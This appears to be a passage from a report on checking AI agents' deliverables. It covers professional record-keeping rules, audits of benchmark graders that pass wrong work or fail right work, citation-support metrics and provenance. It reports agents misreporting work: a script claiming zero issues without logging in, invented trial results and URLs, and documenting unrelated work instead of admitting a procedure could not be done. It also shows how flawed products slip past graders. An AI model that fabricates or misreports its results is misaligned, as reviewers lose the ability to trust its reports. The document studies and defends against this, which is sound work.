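The plant may still be able to release batch 118 after a reading above 8.0 °C. Suppose the manufacturer's tests show that the medicine tolerates up to 24 hours slightly above the limit. The plant's rule allows it to release a warm batch only if the evidence shows that the batch spent no more than 24 hours in that condition.

T-14 was within the limit at 08:00 on 4 March and again at 16:00 on 5 March, 32 hours later. If the missing reading from 08:00 on 5 March had also been within the limit, the warm spell would have lasted less than 24 hours, assuming the room warms and cools slowly. Without that reading, a reviewer can't rule out a longer spell.

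There is one more piece of evidence. A second thermometer, near the cooling unit, showed 7.4 °C at the missing time. That looks reassuring, but the same thermometer had shown 7.3 °C on the previous afternoon, when the corrected T-14 reading was 8.1 °C. The agent might draft this judgment:

> The standard allows no more than 24 hours above 8.0 °C. The evidence is all nine T-14 readings for 2–6 March, both calibration certificates and the second thermometer's log. The judgment is that the batch should not be released on present evidence, because the warm spell may have lasted up to 32 hours. The second thermometer read 7.4 °C at the missing time, but it reads lower than T-14, so this does not show that the batch was within the limit. The judgment assumes that the room's temperature changes slowly. No new laboratory tests of the medicine were done.

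A second assessor may disagree, perhaps because new tests could settle the matter, but can see exactly where the disagreement lies. The bare verdict "Batch 118 fails" would not show this. The agent can only recommend, because FDA's *Part 211 Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* gives the quality unit the authority to approve or reject drug products.

Auditors and property appraisers also judge cases against a standard, though their rules do not apply to medicines. The PCAOB defines the second assessor more precisely than Hua and colleagues do. The audit file must contain enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. That auditor must also be able to find out who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The PCAOB counts an auditor as experienced if they understand auditing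 and have studied the company's industry. The board's original proposal drew on a similar test that the General Accounting Office used for government audits.

This definition helps set the level of detail. The agent doesn't have to explain what a calibration certificate is, because an experienced quality reviewer would know, but it does have to say that the second thermometer is near the cooling unit. A colleague from the same plant might already know this and follow the judgment without it, so a benchmark that used such colleagues as graders could miss the omission.

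AS 1215 also specifies how to identify the evidence. When auditors examine a sample, they can identify it by describing how they chose it. One of the standard's examples is every 40th sales invoice from a particular journal, starting with number 452. A second auditor could pull the same invoices from that description, but not from "reviewed a selection of invoices". For batch 118, "all nine T-14 readings for 2–6 March" is enough to identify the evidence.

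Auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant matters, and records of how they resolved disagreements. Hua and colleagues include conflicts between sources in their entry for investigation but not in their entry for appraisal, and the auditors' rule seems to improve on the latter. If the agent had left out the second thermometer, its reasons would have looked stronger, and a reviewer who later found the 7.4 °C reading would have had to start again.

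Before valuing a property, an appraiser following The Appraisal Foundation's *USPAP 2020-2021 Edition* (2021) had to identify the client, the intended use of the appraisal, the kind of value and the date to which the opinion applied. The same house can have one value on the open market today and another at last year's prices, so a second appraiser can't check the opinion without knowing the kind of value and the date. Hua and colleagues' "standard applied" covers only part of this information.

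The appraiser also chose the *scope of work*, meaning how far to inspect the property and what to research and analyse. The scope had to meet the expectations of regular users of similar appraisals and match what the appraiser's peers would do. The appraiser had to be ready to defend leaving out any method or information that either group would think relevant. In the draft on batch 118, the quality unit can see from the line about laboratory tests that nobody has done them, which a list of the evidence inspected would not show.

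USPAP also had a rule for missing information. If the conditions of an assignment kept the appraiser from getting relevant information, the appraiser had to withdraw unless they could change those conditions or rely on an *extraordinary assumption*. Such an assumption needed a reasonable basis and had to lead to a credible analysis, and the appraiser had to disclose it in the report. In batch 118, the second thermometer gives little basis for assuming that the missing reading was within the limit, and the whole judgment depends on that assumption. An agent that treated the gap as a pass would be making the same assumption without disclosing it.

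Appraisers keep their supporting material in a *workfile*, separate from the client's report. Appraisal Buzz's *The Appraiser's Workfile* quotes the rule that the workfile must exist before the appraiser issues any report. The separation is useful for AI products too, because a client may want two pages while a reviewer needs forty. Requiring the workfile first also makes it harder to invent reasons afterwards. If the plant asked for a verdict first and an explanation later, the agent could write a plausible case for whichever verdict it had given.

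A workfile can refer to documents kept elsewhere instead of including copies. However, the American Society of Appraisers' *USPAP and the Workfile* points out that the appraiser must be able to retrieve those documents for as long as the workfile has to exist, and that information on the internet keeps changing. An AI product that supports its figures with web links could stop meeting this requirement within a month of delivery if the linked pages change.

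### Five more activities

Hua and colleagues' entries for five other common activities follow the same pattern. The examples in the last column continue the thermometer case.

| Activity | What the product should contain | Example from the cold room |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Sources, assumptions, reasoning and a conclusion that the reader can verify | A memo on whether the room warms up every afternoon, with the readings it uses |
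| Inspection | The rule, the item checked, and which findings comply | "Two readings a day required; 9 of 10 present; 08:00 on 5 March does not comply" |
| Design | Constraints, trade-offs and acceptance criteria, in enough detail to build from | A specification for an automatic logger that must send an alert within ten minutes of a missed reading |
| Troubleshooting | The root cause, the evidence for it, the proposed fix, and a check that the problem is gone | "Nobody was on duty at 08:00, according to the rota; rota changed; no gaps in the following two weeks" |
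| Coordination | Who is responsible, what depends on what, what is blocked, and who receives the work next | A plan to move other batches while engineers repair the room, with the quality unit's approval still outstanding |

In the re-check, the plant sets the acceptance criteria and the agent's product has to meet them. The author of a design sets the criteria for something another person will build, so a grader has to judge whether the builder could test them. The ten-minute alert is easy to test, but the builder and the plant could later disagree about whether the logging is "reliable".

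For troubleshooting, Hua and colleagues asked for the diagnosis in the May version of their paper and now ask for the root cause. This may be too demanding. Engineers sometimes get a system working again without learning why it failed, and an agent that must name a root cause may guess. "Cause unknown; restarting the logger restored the readings" would be more useful than a confident wrong explanation.

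The rules for drugs, audits and appraisals support these five entries only indirectly. For example, an investigation under the drug regulations involves troubleshooting, but the regulations do not prescribe how to document a repair to a computer program.

### Where the rules go further and where they disagree

All three professions want to know who did the work, and drug manufacturers and auditors also identify the person who checked it. With names, a reviewer knows whom to ask about the 8.1 °C figure and who is responsible if it is wrong, though names rarely help the reviewer decide whether it is right. Hua and colleagues' entries may omit names because they mostly describe what a reader needs to follow the work. The omission is more serious when an AI agent does the work, because a model's name does not identify anyone who can answer for the result.

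Professions differ on when the record must exist. Drug manufacturers record each activity as they perform it. Appraisers need a workfile before they issue the report. Auditors must finish their procedures and supervisory reviews before the report's release, but they then have up to 14 days to assemble the final file. The limit was previously 45 days (Federal Register, 2024). After the deadline, auditors may add documents but must not delete any. The drug rule would suit the temperature log, because nobody can measure the 5 March temperature later. Recording at the time matters less for a calculation that anyone can repeat from saved figures.

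Retention periods also differ. A drug manufacturer counts from the batch's expiry date, while an auditor keeps the file for seven years after the report's release. McKissock's *USPAP Record Keeping Rule* explains that appraisers must keep workfiles for at least five years if the assignment involves no testimony, and advises keeping them longer because clients may still be able to sue and state regulators can still take action. These periods seem to depend at least partly on how long somebody might need to answer for the work. A benchmark can't adopt one period for all record-keeping, so the task has to specify which rule applies.

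The rules also differ in how much they prescribe. The batch-record regulation lists the required contents, which a reviewer can check item by item. Auditors must document enough for an experienced outsider to understand the file, and more where the risk or the amount of judgment is greater. USPAP does not dictate the form of a report. A list is easier to turn into test code, but an agent could fill in every item and still leave the reviewer unable to follow its reasoning, which the auditors' requirement is meant to prevent.

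A benchmark designer should not add all these rules to a rubric. If a task requires the agent to follow the drug regulations, but the grader ignores a missing name for the person who checked a step, that is an evaluation gap. If neither the task nor the benchmark's claims mention the regulations, the missing name is a scope boundary, however important it would be in a real plant. The rules help the designer state what the score leaves out, and they give a buyer in a regulated industry a list to compare with the benchmark's tasks.

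Professional rules are weaker evidence that good records catch errors. They show what regulators and professional bodies demand, but none comes with a comparison of error rates between firms that kept such records and firms that did not. Some of the demands may serve other purposes, such as assigning blame or defending a lawsuit. Several professions arrived at similar requirements, which is mildly encouraging, but they may have borrowed from one another, as the PCAOB did from government auditors.

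People do not always follow the rules, either. FDA wrote in 2018 that its inspectors had increasingly found data integrity violations, which could mean that records were getting worse or that inspectors were looking harder. A well-kept record can also be false. If the technician had invented a reading of 6.8 °C for 5 March and entered it at 08:00 under the right name, the record would have looked complete, and the agent's re-check would have found ten readings out of ten.

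## Audits of graders: what wrong work can pass

The invented temperature reading would have passed the re-check because the agent had nothing to compare it with. Benchmark designers usually supply the source files, but their graders often don't compare the work against them. A grader may pass any file that has the right column headings and isn't empty, whatever the rows contain.

Anyone with a copy of the grader can look for this problem without running an AI agent. The auditor reads the task and lists everything in the product that the source determines. If the task is to copy a staff list to a server, the source determines every name and email address, but not how the agent writes the script. The auditor then reads the test code or rubric and marks each item that the grader compares with the source. An agent could apparently get any unmarked item wrong without losing points, but another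 check elsewhere in the code may catch the error. To find out, the auditor makes a product with exactly that error and runs the grader on it.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A thorough audit also runs correct products that differ from the one the designers had in mind, because graders make two kinds of mistake. A *false acceptance* is a pass for a wrong product, and a *false rejection* is a fail for a right one. Suppose experts establish that 40 of 100 products are right, and the grader gives these verdicts:

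| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| 40 right products | 36 | 4 |
| 60 wrong products | 12 | 48 |

The grader passes 12 of the 60 wrong products, a false acceptance rate of 20%, and fails 4 of the 40 right ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. The benchmark score is therefore 48%, when the true figure is 40%. If the grader had failed 12 of the right products instead of 4, the score would have been 40%, even though 24 verdicts were wrong.

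An auditor who rechecks only the 52 failures will find that 4 of them, about 8%, were wrongly failed. The false rejection rate is the share of all correct products that were failed, so the auditor can't calculate it from the failures alone. The auditor will also miss the 12 wrong products that passed. A strict grader isn't necessarily a good one, because a grader that fails everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but also fails all the correct work.

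### Uploaded records in APEX-SWE

Hua and colleagues audited the tests for all 25 public APEX-SWE tasks that involve connecting several services. In one task, the agent has to write a script that uploads a file named users.csv to a dated location in a simulated cloud storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with users.csv.

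Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five dummy users from an internal specification, one uploaded only the first row of users.csv, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, as did the benchmark's own reference solution. They then added one line of test code that compares the uploaded rows with users.csv. The reference solution still passed, and the three faulty scripts failed. The missing comparison was an evaluation gap because the instructions tell the agent to upload that file.

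Another task requires an archive of customer-support tickets. Hua and colleagues ran a script that never contacted the ticketing system, uploaded a table with headings but no rows, and reported zero archived tickets. It passed all 14 tests. The GPT-5.1 Codex script that reported "0 completed issues" without ever logging in had much the same fault, but it failed its task's tests.

Hua and colleagues rated the tests for each of the 25 tasks as *full* if they checked everything in the main product that the source determines, *partial* if they checked some of it, and *none* if they checked only things like format and location. They rated 12 tasks full, 10 partial and 3 none, so a product with altered contents could pass in 13 of the 25. One partial task involves emails to customers who abandoned a shopping cart. Its tests look for a dollar sign in the message, but don't check the cart's actual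 total or whether the email went to the customer who left the cart. In another, the tests compare customer "health scores" with the order and ticket counts in the agent's own report, but never compare those counts with the underlying records, so an agent that invented the counts and then calculated consistently from them would pass.

Products with many records fared worst. Ten of the 12 full tasks produce a single record or value, while 11 of the other 13 produce a collection. This is probably because a test for one ticket needs only one expected value, but a test for a whole table has to read the source, match each row and detect missing or extra ones. It is quicker to check only that the table isn't empty. Human reviewers are also least likely to check every row when a table is long.

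Even a full rating leaves some errors uncaught. In a task about closing a customer's account, the tests still pass if the script also changes other customers' records. In a task that copies certain users from a database into a contact list, they still pass if the list includes users who should have been left out. The public scoring program also counts a test as not failed if a service error caused it to be skipped.

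Two authors rated the 25 tasks separately and agreed on 21, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They clarified the definitions, and a third author then matched the agreed ratings on all 25, for a kappa of 1.00. Because awkward cases among these same tasks had prompted the clarifications, a fresh set would be a better test. The users.csv task was one of those cases. It counts as partial instead of none because its tests check the column headings, which also appear in the source file.

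The larger limitation is that Hua and colleagues counted the tasks where a wrong product could pass, 13 out of 25, but did not measure how often wrong products passed. If agents nearly always copy the rows correctly, the published APEX-SWE scores are hardly inflated. Running the extra comparisons on products that agents have already submitted would show how much the scores are inflated. Hua and colleagues also ran altered products for only two of the 13 tasks and judged the other 11 from the test code. The 25 tasks are a small public sample that excludes the half of the benchmark in which agents repair faults.

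### One task each from GDPval and OfficeQA Pro

Hua and colleagues examined one task from each of their other two benchmarks. In the GDPval task, the AI acts as a federal grants manager and builds a tool to assess how risky an applicant is. The public rubric awards up to 54 points, mostly for things like formatting, length, topics covered and citations of the federal grant rules. The request requires the tool to work for every type of applicant, but no criterion checks this. The request also makes an exception for conflicts of interest, while the rubric calls for a yes/no question on every topic. A model could therefore lose points for following the instructions.

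Both are evaluation gaps in the rubric. They matter less for GDPval's main results, because the experts who compared the deliverables could notice either problem. A real grants office would also need an approval signature and an archive copy, which Hua and colleagues class as a scope boundary.

The OfficeQA Pro task is the question about defense spending in 1940 and 1953. The grader checks only the final number, which Hua and colleagues say leaves three evaluation gaps. It does not check the monthly totals or the price-index value, which the question specifies, or whether the agent used the right Bulletins, which the benchmark's claim about grounded reasoning implies it should. A model that had memorised the answer during training would get full marks. Hua and colleagues suggest asking for the tables and extracted figures along with the number. The benchmark could then report how often agents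 were right and, separately, how often their correct answers were based on the archive.

These gaps seem less serious than the one in APEX-SWE, because the right total is hard to reach by luck, but a script that scrambles every email address will pass every time. One task per benchmark is too few to tell how common either problem is.

### Near-misses on other benchmarks

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the official graders of six benchmarks by running work products against them. For several benchmarks, they turned a correct solution into *near-misses*, for example by leaving out one step or changing one value slightly. They also submitted the result of doing nothing, which should fail.

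One of the six was τ²-bench, in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer and can change a company's database. Of its 146 airline and banking tasks, 57 had graders that missed something. In 33 of these, the grader failed an agent that did nothing, but it passed at least one near-miss. On average, the graders for these 33 tasks caught only 53% of the near-misses. The other 24 were airline tasks in which the correct response leaves the database unchanged, as does doing nothing. In 23 of them, the grader had nothing else to check, so an agent that did nothing earned full marks.

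Zhang and colleagues also audited Agents' Last Exam, whose tasks include data processing, statistics and option pricing. An AI auditor read about 43,000 lines of grading code for 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected defects. A second AI tried to refute them, and 158 remained. Zhang and colleagues could run counterexamples for 70 of these. They confirmed 36 and refuted 2, and nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks on their system. Of the 82 tasks, 27 had at least one confirmed defect. That number rises to 62 if the unconfirmed defects are also real.

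Of the 158 defects confirmed after attempts to refute them, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One lenient grader compared five overall counts but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". Another, for a survival analysis, searched the script for five text patterns without running it, and passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. One overly strict grader gave zero to standard commands for a widely used job scheduler.

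Carefully made graders also had weaknesses. DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, uses tests written by hand so that any working solution can pass. Zhang and colleagues considered these the strongest official graders they examined, but in 36 of 106 tasks the tests gave full marks to a correct repair with one block of changes removed.

These figures count the tasks in which someone looked for a flaw and found one. As with APEX-SWE, they don't measure how many published passes were wrong.

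### Right work that fails

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the opposite error, successful work scored as a failure. They took 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In each run, an agent operated websites or desktop software. Two AI models judged from the agent's actions and screenshots whether it had really failed. Two groups of people judged 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

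They concluded that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 22%. In 16 of the 23 cases, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected its work. For example, one agent correctly listed the single-book recommendations among the top ten posts in a books forum, and the grader marked it as a failure. In the other 7 cases, the task was impossible. One task was to report the battery percentage of a simulated computer that had no battery.

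The errors varied with how the benchmark graded its tasks. On WebArena, which matches text, web addresses and page contents, the grader had wrongly rejected 5 of 23. On WorkArena, which checks fields in business records, Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24. That is mildly encouraging for graders that compare records, but a grader with a true error rate of 5% would show no errors in a sample of 24 more than a quarter of the time. The judgments are also uncertain. On the 104 runs that everyone judged, the share of verdicts called wrong ranged from 8% to 20%, depending on the judge. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures and did not check the passes, so the 15.3% is neither a false rejection rate nor evidence that the scores are too low overall.

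A few wrongly failed runs can distort a low pass rate a lot. *FrontierPhysics* is a benchmark of 56 research tasks that physicists built from their own projects. You, Ke and colleagues (2026) reported that experts reviewed all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra and found nine that had been wrongly failed. Those were only 6% of the 143 failures, but correcting them raised passes from 25 to 34 and the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. Reviewers had checked draft tasks for a common fault, a numerical tolerance so tight that it failed a correct physical model.

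False rejection gets much worse when AI models write the graders. Developers increasingly want them to, because writing graders by hand is slow. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks, had each model write a program to grade solutions, and tested these graders on 4,993 hidden examples, both valid and invalid. Depending on the model, the graders rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid work but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid work. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% of the valid work.

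Most of the false rejections came from graders that rejected every example they were given. One grader, for a task about a credit-card customer, rejected all nine valid solutions because they looked up the customer's past disputes. The task allowed this harmless lookup, but the grader's list of permitted tools omitted it. Another grader counted the office items in an order. Its keyword list omitted headphones, so it found two items instead of three and also rejected all nine valid solutions.

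The models could test their graders before submitting them, but these tests often missed the problem. In the credit-card task, the model's trial solution never used the lookup, so running the grader on it couldn't reveal that the list was incomplete. Yin and colleagues recommend varying something the task permits and checking that the grader still passes the result. Their measurements depend on the official graders being right, so they screened those graders first and dropped 45 tasks with defects. In 35 of those, all from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, the program that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

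Zhang and colleagues also found AI-written graders too strict, while official graders were more often too lenient. The two papers share three authors, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. Official graders may be too lenient because designers test them mainly on a reference solution, which has to pass, and may never try one that is almost correct.

### Which evidence should decide

A grader for a customer-service task may have access to both the conversation and the database. Zhang and colleagues require the grader to compare the database before and after the task for every requirement that this comparison can settle, and nothing in the conversation can overturn a failure. They give the database priority because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. The grader consults the trajectory only for what the final state can't show, such as whether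 the agent told the customer about a fee.

Zhang and colleagues give a banking example in which the agent must verify a customer's identity and log the check before handling her request. They took a correct run and deleted the step that logged the check. The customer still gave her date of birth in the conversation, and an AI-written grader without the rule accepted that as verification. The grader written under the rule required the database entry and failed the run, which matched the official verdict.

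The database record can also be false, since an agent could log an identity check without asking the customer anything. The rule allows a grader to require both the log entry and the question in the conversation, and for a step like this the grader probably should.

When the evidence can't show whether a requirement was met, Zhang and colleagues want the grader to declare the requirement unchecked instead of inventing a test. In one task, an agent had to predict which positions in some protein sequences carried an unnamed feature. Two AI-written graders computed their own answers, required an exact match and failed the correct solution because their answers were wrong. The graders written under the rule checked only the format and whether each position held the right kind of amino acid. They passed the correct solution, but they would also pass many incorrect ones that picked the wrong positions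 with the right kind of amino acid. Anyone who reads the score therefore needs to see which requirements were unchecked, or a pass will look like stronger evidence than it is.

How much the rule helps is unclear. On τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues' system agreed with the official verdicts at a kappa of 0.787, which fell to 0.726 when they removed the instructions about evidence. Rerunning another system with identical settings changed its score by 0.083, so the drop could be noise. Removing their general advice on writing checks lowered agreement much more, to 0.250. That advice includes judging outcomes instead of implementation details and using the loosest comparison that still separates right work from wrong.

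### Writing a criterion that compares the product with its source

For the users.csv task, a designer might begin with "the script uploads a user file", which all three faulty scripts satisfy. The designer might then write the stricter "the script opens users.csv with the standard library and uploads it in one request". This would fail an agent that used a different library or sent the file in two parts, though the task forbade neither. It would also pass a script that opened the file, scrambled the addresses and uploaded the result in one request.

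A better criterion would be "Each row of users.csv appears exactly once in the uploaded file, with every field unchanged, and the file has no other rows." It specifies the source, the product and what has to match, without mentioning the script. The dummy users, the single row and the scrambled addresses each violate a specific part of it. The designer still has to decide whether row order matters and, if it does, say so in the instructions.

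The same form works for a rubric. A grader can check line by line that "every spending figure in the memo appears in the table it cites, for the year the memo gives", whereas "the memo is well sourced" leaves the grader to guess. The writer can still organise the memo in any way. The rubric also needs a criterion that lists the figures the memo must include, because a memo with no figures would satisfy the criterion about cited tables.

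When a task has no known answer to compare with, the grader's designer can sometimes create test cases that do. In a task from a scientific version of Terminal-Bench, the agent writes a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The files include a placeholder program that always gives the centre of the plate. A grader that checked only for a valid position passed the placeholder. Zhang and colleagues' grader altered the signals to imitate damage at three known points and required an answer within three centimetres of each. This grader, which used no information about the reference solution's method, passed that solution and failed the placeholder.

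A grading criterion should cover method when the task prescribes one. If the instructions require a second person's approval before a payment, an otherwise correct payment made without that approval is wrong work. Dong and colleagues say a grader should check exactly what the task states. This works only if the task states everything that matters, and task writers easily overlook choices that seem obvious to them.

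AI models can help find these oversights. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which has a model compare a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and software environment and report contradictions. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that experts had already reviewed, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. One task's instructions named one data file while the reference solution read another. Another task asked for a list of drugs as chemical codes, but its grader searched the list for drug names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

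On 50 biology tasks, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that human experts had identified, while the best single model found 13. All five also flagged a problem the experts had missed, a reference solution that silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. The check cost less than $15 and produced 383 reports, many of them duplicates or minor. Tu and colleagues say that sorting through the 272 that didn't match a known problem took under an hour.

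Before releasing a task, a designer can run the grader on a handful of products. For users.csv, the grader should pass the reference solution and a correct file from a script written in a completely different way. It should fail an empty upload, a file with one row missing, and a file with one address changed. The existing six tests would have failed only the empty upload.

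## Measurements of source support and provenance in AI deliverables

A grader can check uploaded rows against users.csv because the task supplies that file. For a market report or literature review, the writer chooses the sources, so a reviewer has to work from the citations. Many of these documents now come from deep-research systems, which search the web by themselves and write long reports with citations.

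Suppose one of these reports gives US defense spending for 1953 and links to a Treasury Bulletin. A reviewer can ask four questions about the link, and a yes to any one of them still leaves something unresolved.

| Question | How to check | What a yes leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a citation? | Look beside the claim | The link may lead nowhere |
| Does the source exist? | Open the link | The page may not contain the figure |
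| Does it support the claim? | Read the passage | The agent may have got the figure elsewhere |
| Did the claim come from it? | Change the source and run the agent again | The source may be wrong |

### Links that work and links that support

Leading commercial models and deep-research agents invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). In an example from *ReportBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro supported a claim with a link to a page that did not exist. A program can easily test every address, but a page that fails to open may still exist. Under the grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep-research reports, failure to retrieve a page does not count as contradicting the claim.

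Real links to pages that lack the stated fact seem to be a bigger problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scores reports by 14 models separately on whether links worked, whether the pages were on topic, and whether the facts were accurate. The links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest score for every provider. It fell further when models searched more, while the other two scores stayed about the same. A reader who only checks that a few links lead to relevant pages therefore learns little about whether the facts are accurate.

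In *CompareDR*, an AI grader judges the citation and the fact separately. It may use only the pages the report cited to judge the citation, but it may also use other evidence to judge the fact. For example, if a report cites one Bulletin for a 1953 figure that appears in a different Bulletin instead, the fact passes but the citation does not. A source that supports only part of a claim counts as partial support.

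Published figures for citation quality vary a lot, partly because studies measure different things. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* quotes two earlier benchmarks. In one, which assumed that the links would open, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

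Two common measures are *citation recall*, the share of claims that their cited sources support, and *citation precision*, the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose a report makes 20 factual claims, and 16 of them have citations, for a total of 24 citations. A checker finds that the cited sources fully support 12 of the claims, and that 18 of the citations support their claims. Recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and precision is 18 out of 24, or 75%.

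A developer could also report that the sources support 12 of the 16 cited claims, or 75%, which leaves out the four claims that nobody can trace. An agent could reach perfect precision by citing only five claims, with its safest citation for each, but its recall would fall to 25%. Readers therefore need to know the denominator of any single percentage.

Low recall doesn't show where the errors arose. In many deep-research systems, several agents pass notes to one another before a lead agent writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation errors through three such systems. In the two with stronger models, the lower-level agents mostly invented material, while the lead agent mostly made citation errors. In the system with a smaller model, agents invented material at every stage. Fixes based on this diagnosis substantially improved the citations.

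### The history of one cell

A citation usually leads to a document, but a reviewer of a spreadsheet may have to trace a single cell. In 2001 the database researchers Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan distinguished two kinds of provenance for a value in a query result. *Where-provenance* is the place in the source data that supplied the value. *Why-provenance* is the set of source records that caused it to appear in the result.

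In the cold-room case, suppose the plant's software lists batch 118 among the batches to hold. The where-provenance of the number 118 is the batch field in the storage log, which does not explain the hold. The why-provenance includes the 7.6 °C reading on 4 March, the corrected certificate, and the record that places batch 118 in the room at the time. A manager who wanted to contest the hold would need those three records.

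PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes histories like this in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a value. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. "Agent" has a wider meaning here than elsewhere, because it covers any person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity. PROV also names the relations between them, such as usage, generation, derivation and revision. The cell that holds the corrected reading for batch 118 would have this history:

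| PROV term | Record for the cell containing 8.1 °C |
|---|---|
| Entities | The raw reading of 7.6 °C; certificate C-201A; the value 8.1 °C |
| Activity | The recalculation |
| Agent | The AI agent that ran the recalculation for the plant |
| Usage | The recalculation used the reading and the certificate |
| Generation | The recalculation produced 8.1 °C |
| Derivation | 8.1 °C comes from 7.6 °C plus the 0.5 °C correction |
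| Revision | 8.1 °C replaces the earlier 7.8 °C |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in their survey of evidence tracing in AI agents, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, that PROV needed additions. PROV describes how things came about and doesn't compare what they say, so it has no relation for support or contradiction. A PROV record could show that the agent used the second thermometer's log when it drafted its judgment on the batch, but not that the log's 7.4 °C reading counts against that judgment. They also found a difficulty with invalidation, which in PROV ends an entity's existence. The old certificate, C-201, is still in the file, and the plant only has to stop relying on it.

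*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) makes a similar case for deep-research agents. It proposes linking every key claim to specific evidence, keeping contradictions visible, and making each check easy enough for people to do many of them.

### A review that cites its own notes

A product can also cite an intermediate record, such as the agent's notes, that cites the source. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) measures how often each of these links holds in a system that reviews scientific papers. As the system reads, it logs the paper's claims, its own open questions and its findings, with the section each came from and a history of changes. Every strength or weakness in the finished review must cite log entries, and the software rejects a point that cites none or cites an entry that doesn't exist.

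Two people audited 120 review points from 30 papers, which together cited 172 log entries. The entries supported 118 of the points (98.3%), but only 150 of the entries (87.2%) were faithful to the paper. As a result, 101 points (84.2%) passed both checks. Of the 19 that failed, 17 matched the log but failed because the log entries were inaccurate, so an auditor who compared the review only with the log would have caught just the other two.

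ProReviewer often took a number from the wrong row or column of a table, and 60% of these misreadings involved tables with complicated headers. In other cases it recorded a result correctly but added an explanation that the paper never gave. It runs on a small 8-billion-parameter model, so larger models may misread fewer tables.

Good tracing didn't make the system good at finding faults. Fang and colleagues also gave it 115 papers, each with one planted logical error. It reported 27% of the errors, the best result among seven systems. Sometimes it noted the error in its log but left it out of the review.

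### Spreadsheets, audit files and charts

In a financial spreadsheet, much of a figure's provenance is in its formula, which shows the inputs the figure depends on and recalculates it when they change. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests for this as part of 100 tasks typical of junior investment bankers, which took human bankers five hours on average. Experienced bankers wrote the rubrics, which contain about 150 criteria per task, each weighted 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). An AI grader applies the rubrics and agrees with bankers about as often as they agree with one another.

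The criteria fall into six categories. *Transparency & Auditability* covers the origin of data, the disclosure of assumptions and other evidence that a result is trustworthy. The other five cover technical correctness, readiness for the client, instruction following, internal consistency, and risk and compliance. Of nine models, GPT-5.4 did best on transparency, instruction following and consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on client readiness and on risk and compliance. Its deliverables looked promising, but clicking on the cells of its financial models showed that most of the key values were fixed numbers instead of formulas, which bankers consider unacceptable.

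GPT-5.4 had the same fault in some tasks. In one, the agent had to build a spreadsheet showing how buying PagerDuty would affect Datadog's earnings per share under three ways of paying for it. The agent did the calculations in a separate Python script and pasted in the results, so if a banker changed the purchase price, no other figure would update. The deliverable scored 22 out of 100.

In another task, the agent had to compare several drugs and cite the trials behind its figures. It noted that it was looking for a firmer source for one drug to avoid relying on memory. Its search for the manufacturer's filings returned nothing, but it still put specific trial results for that drug on the slide. Lau and colleagues attribute 13% of GPT-5.4's classified failures to invented or ungrounded material like this.

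A total score can hide a missing source. If the weights in a rubric add up to 600, failing to source a critical figure lowers the score by 10 points, or less than 2% of the total. This is a reason to report categories separately and to count critical failures. GPT-5.4 led the overall ranking, but it met every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks, and bankers rated none of the AI deliverables they reviewed as ready to send. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so newer models may well do better.

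A figure can also have a real, supporting source that is the wrong one to rely on. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 45 audit workpapers to complete from the files of six invented companies, about 179 per company. Some agents checked the amounts customers owed against the client's own cash receipts report instead of a bank statement. The report may well contain the right amount, so a citation check would pass it. An auditor would object because the audit is supposed to test the client's own records.

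Agents also tended not to leave items open. One procedure concerned events after the end of the financial year, but the files contained no information from that period. Agents documented work on transactions from the year itself instead of saying they could not perform the procedure.

A workpaper passed only if it met every applicable check in its rubric, about ten on average. The results for the top three models were:

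| Model | Workpapers passed | Checks met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.2% | 95.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47.2% | 91.1% |

Each model tried every workpaper eight times, and Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 44.4% of the workpapers. The rubrics check only part of each workpaper, so one that passes may still contain errors in the unchecked parts.

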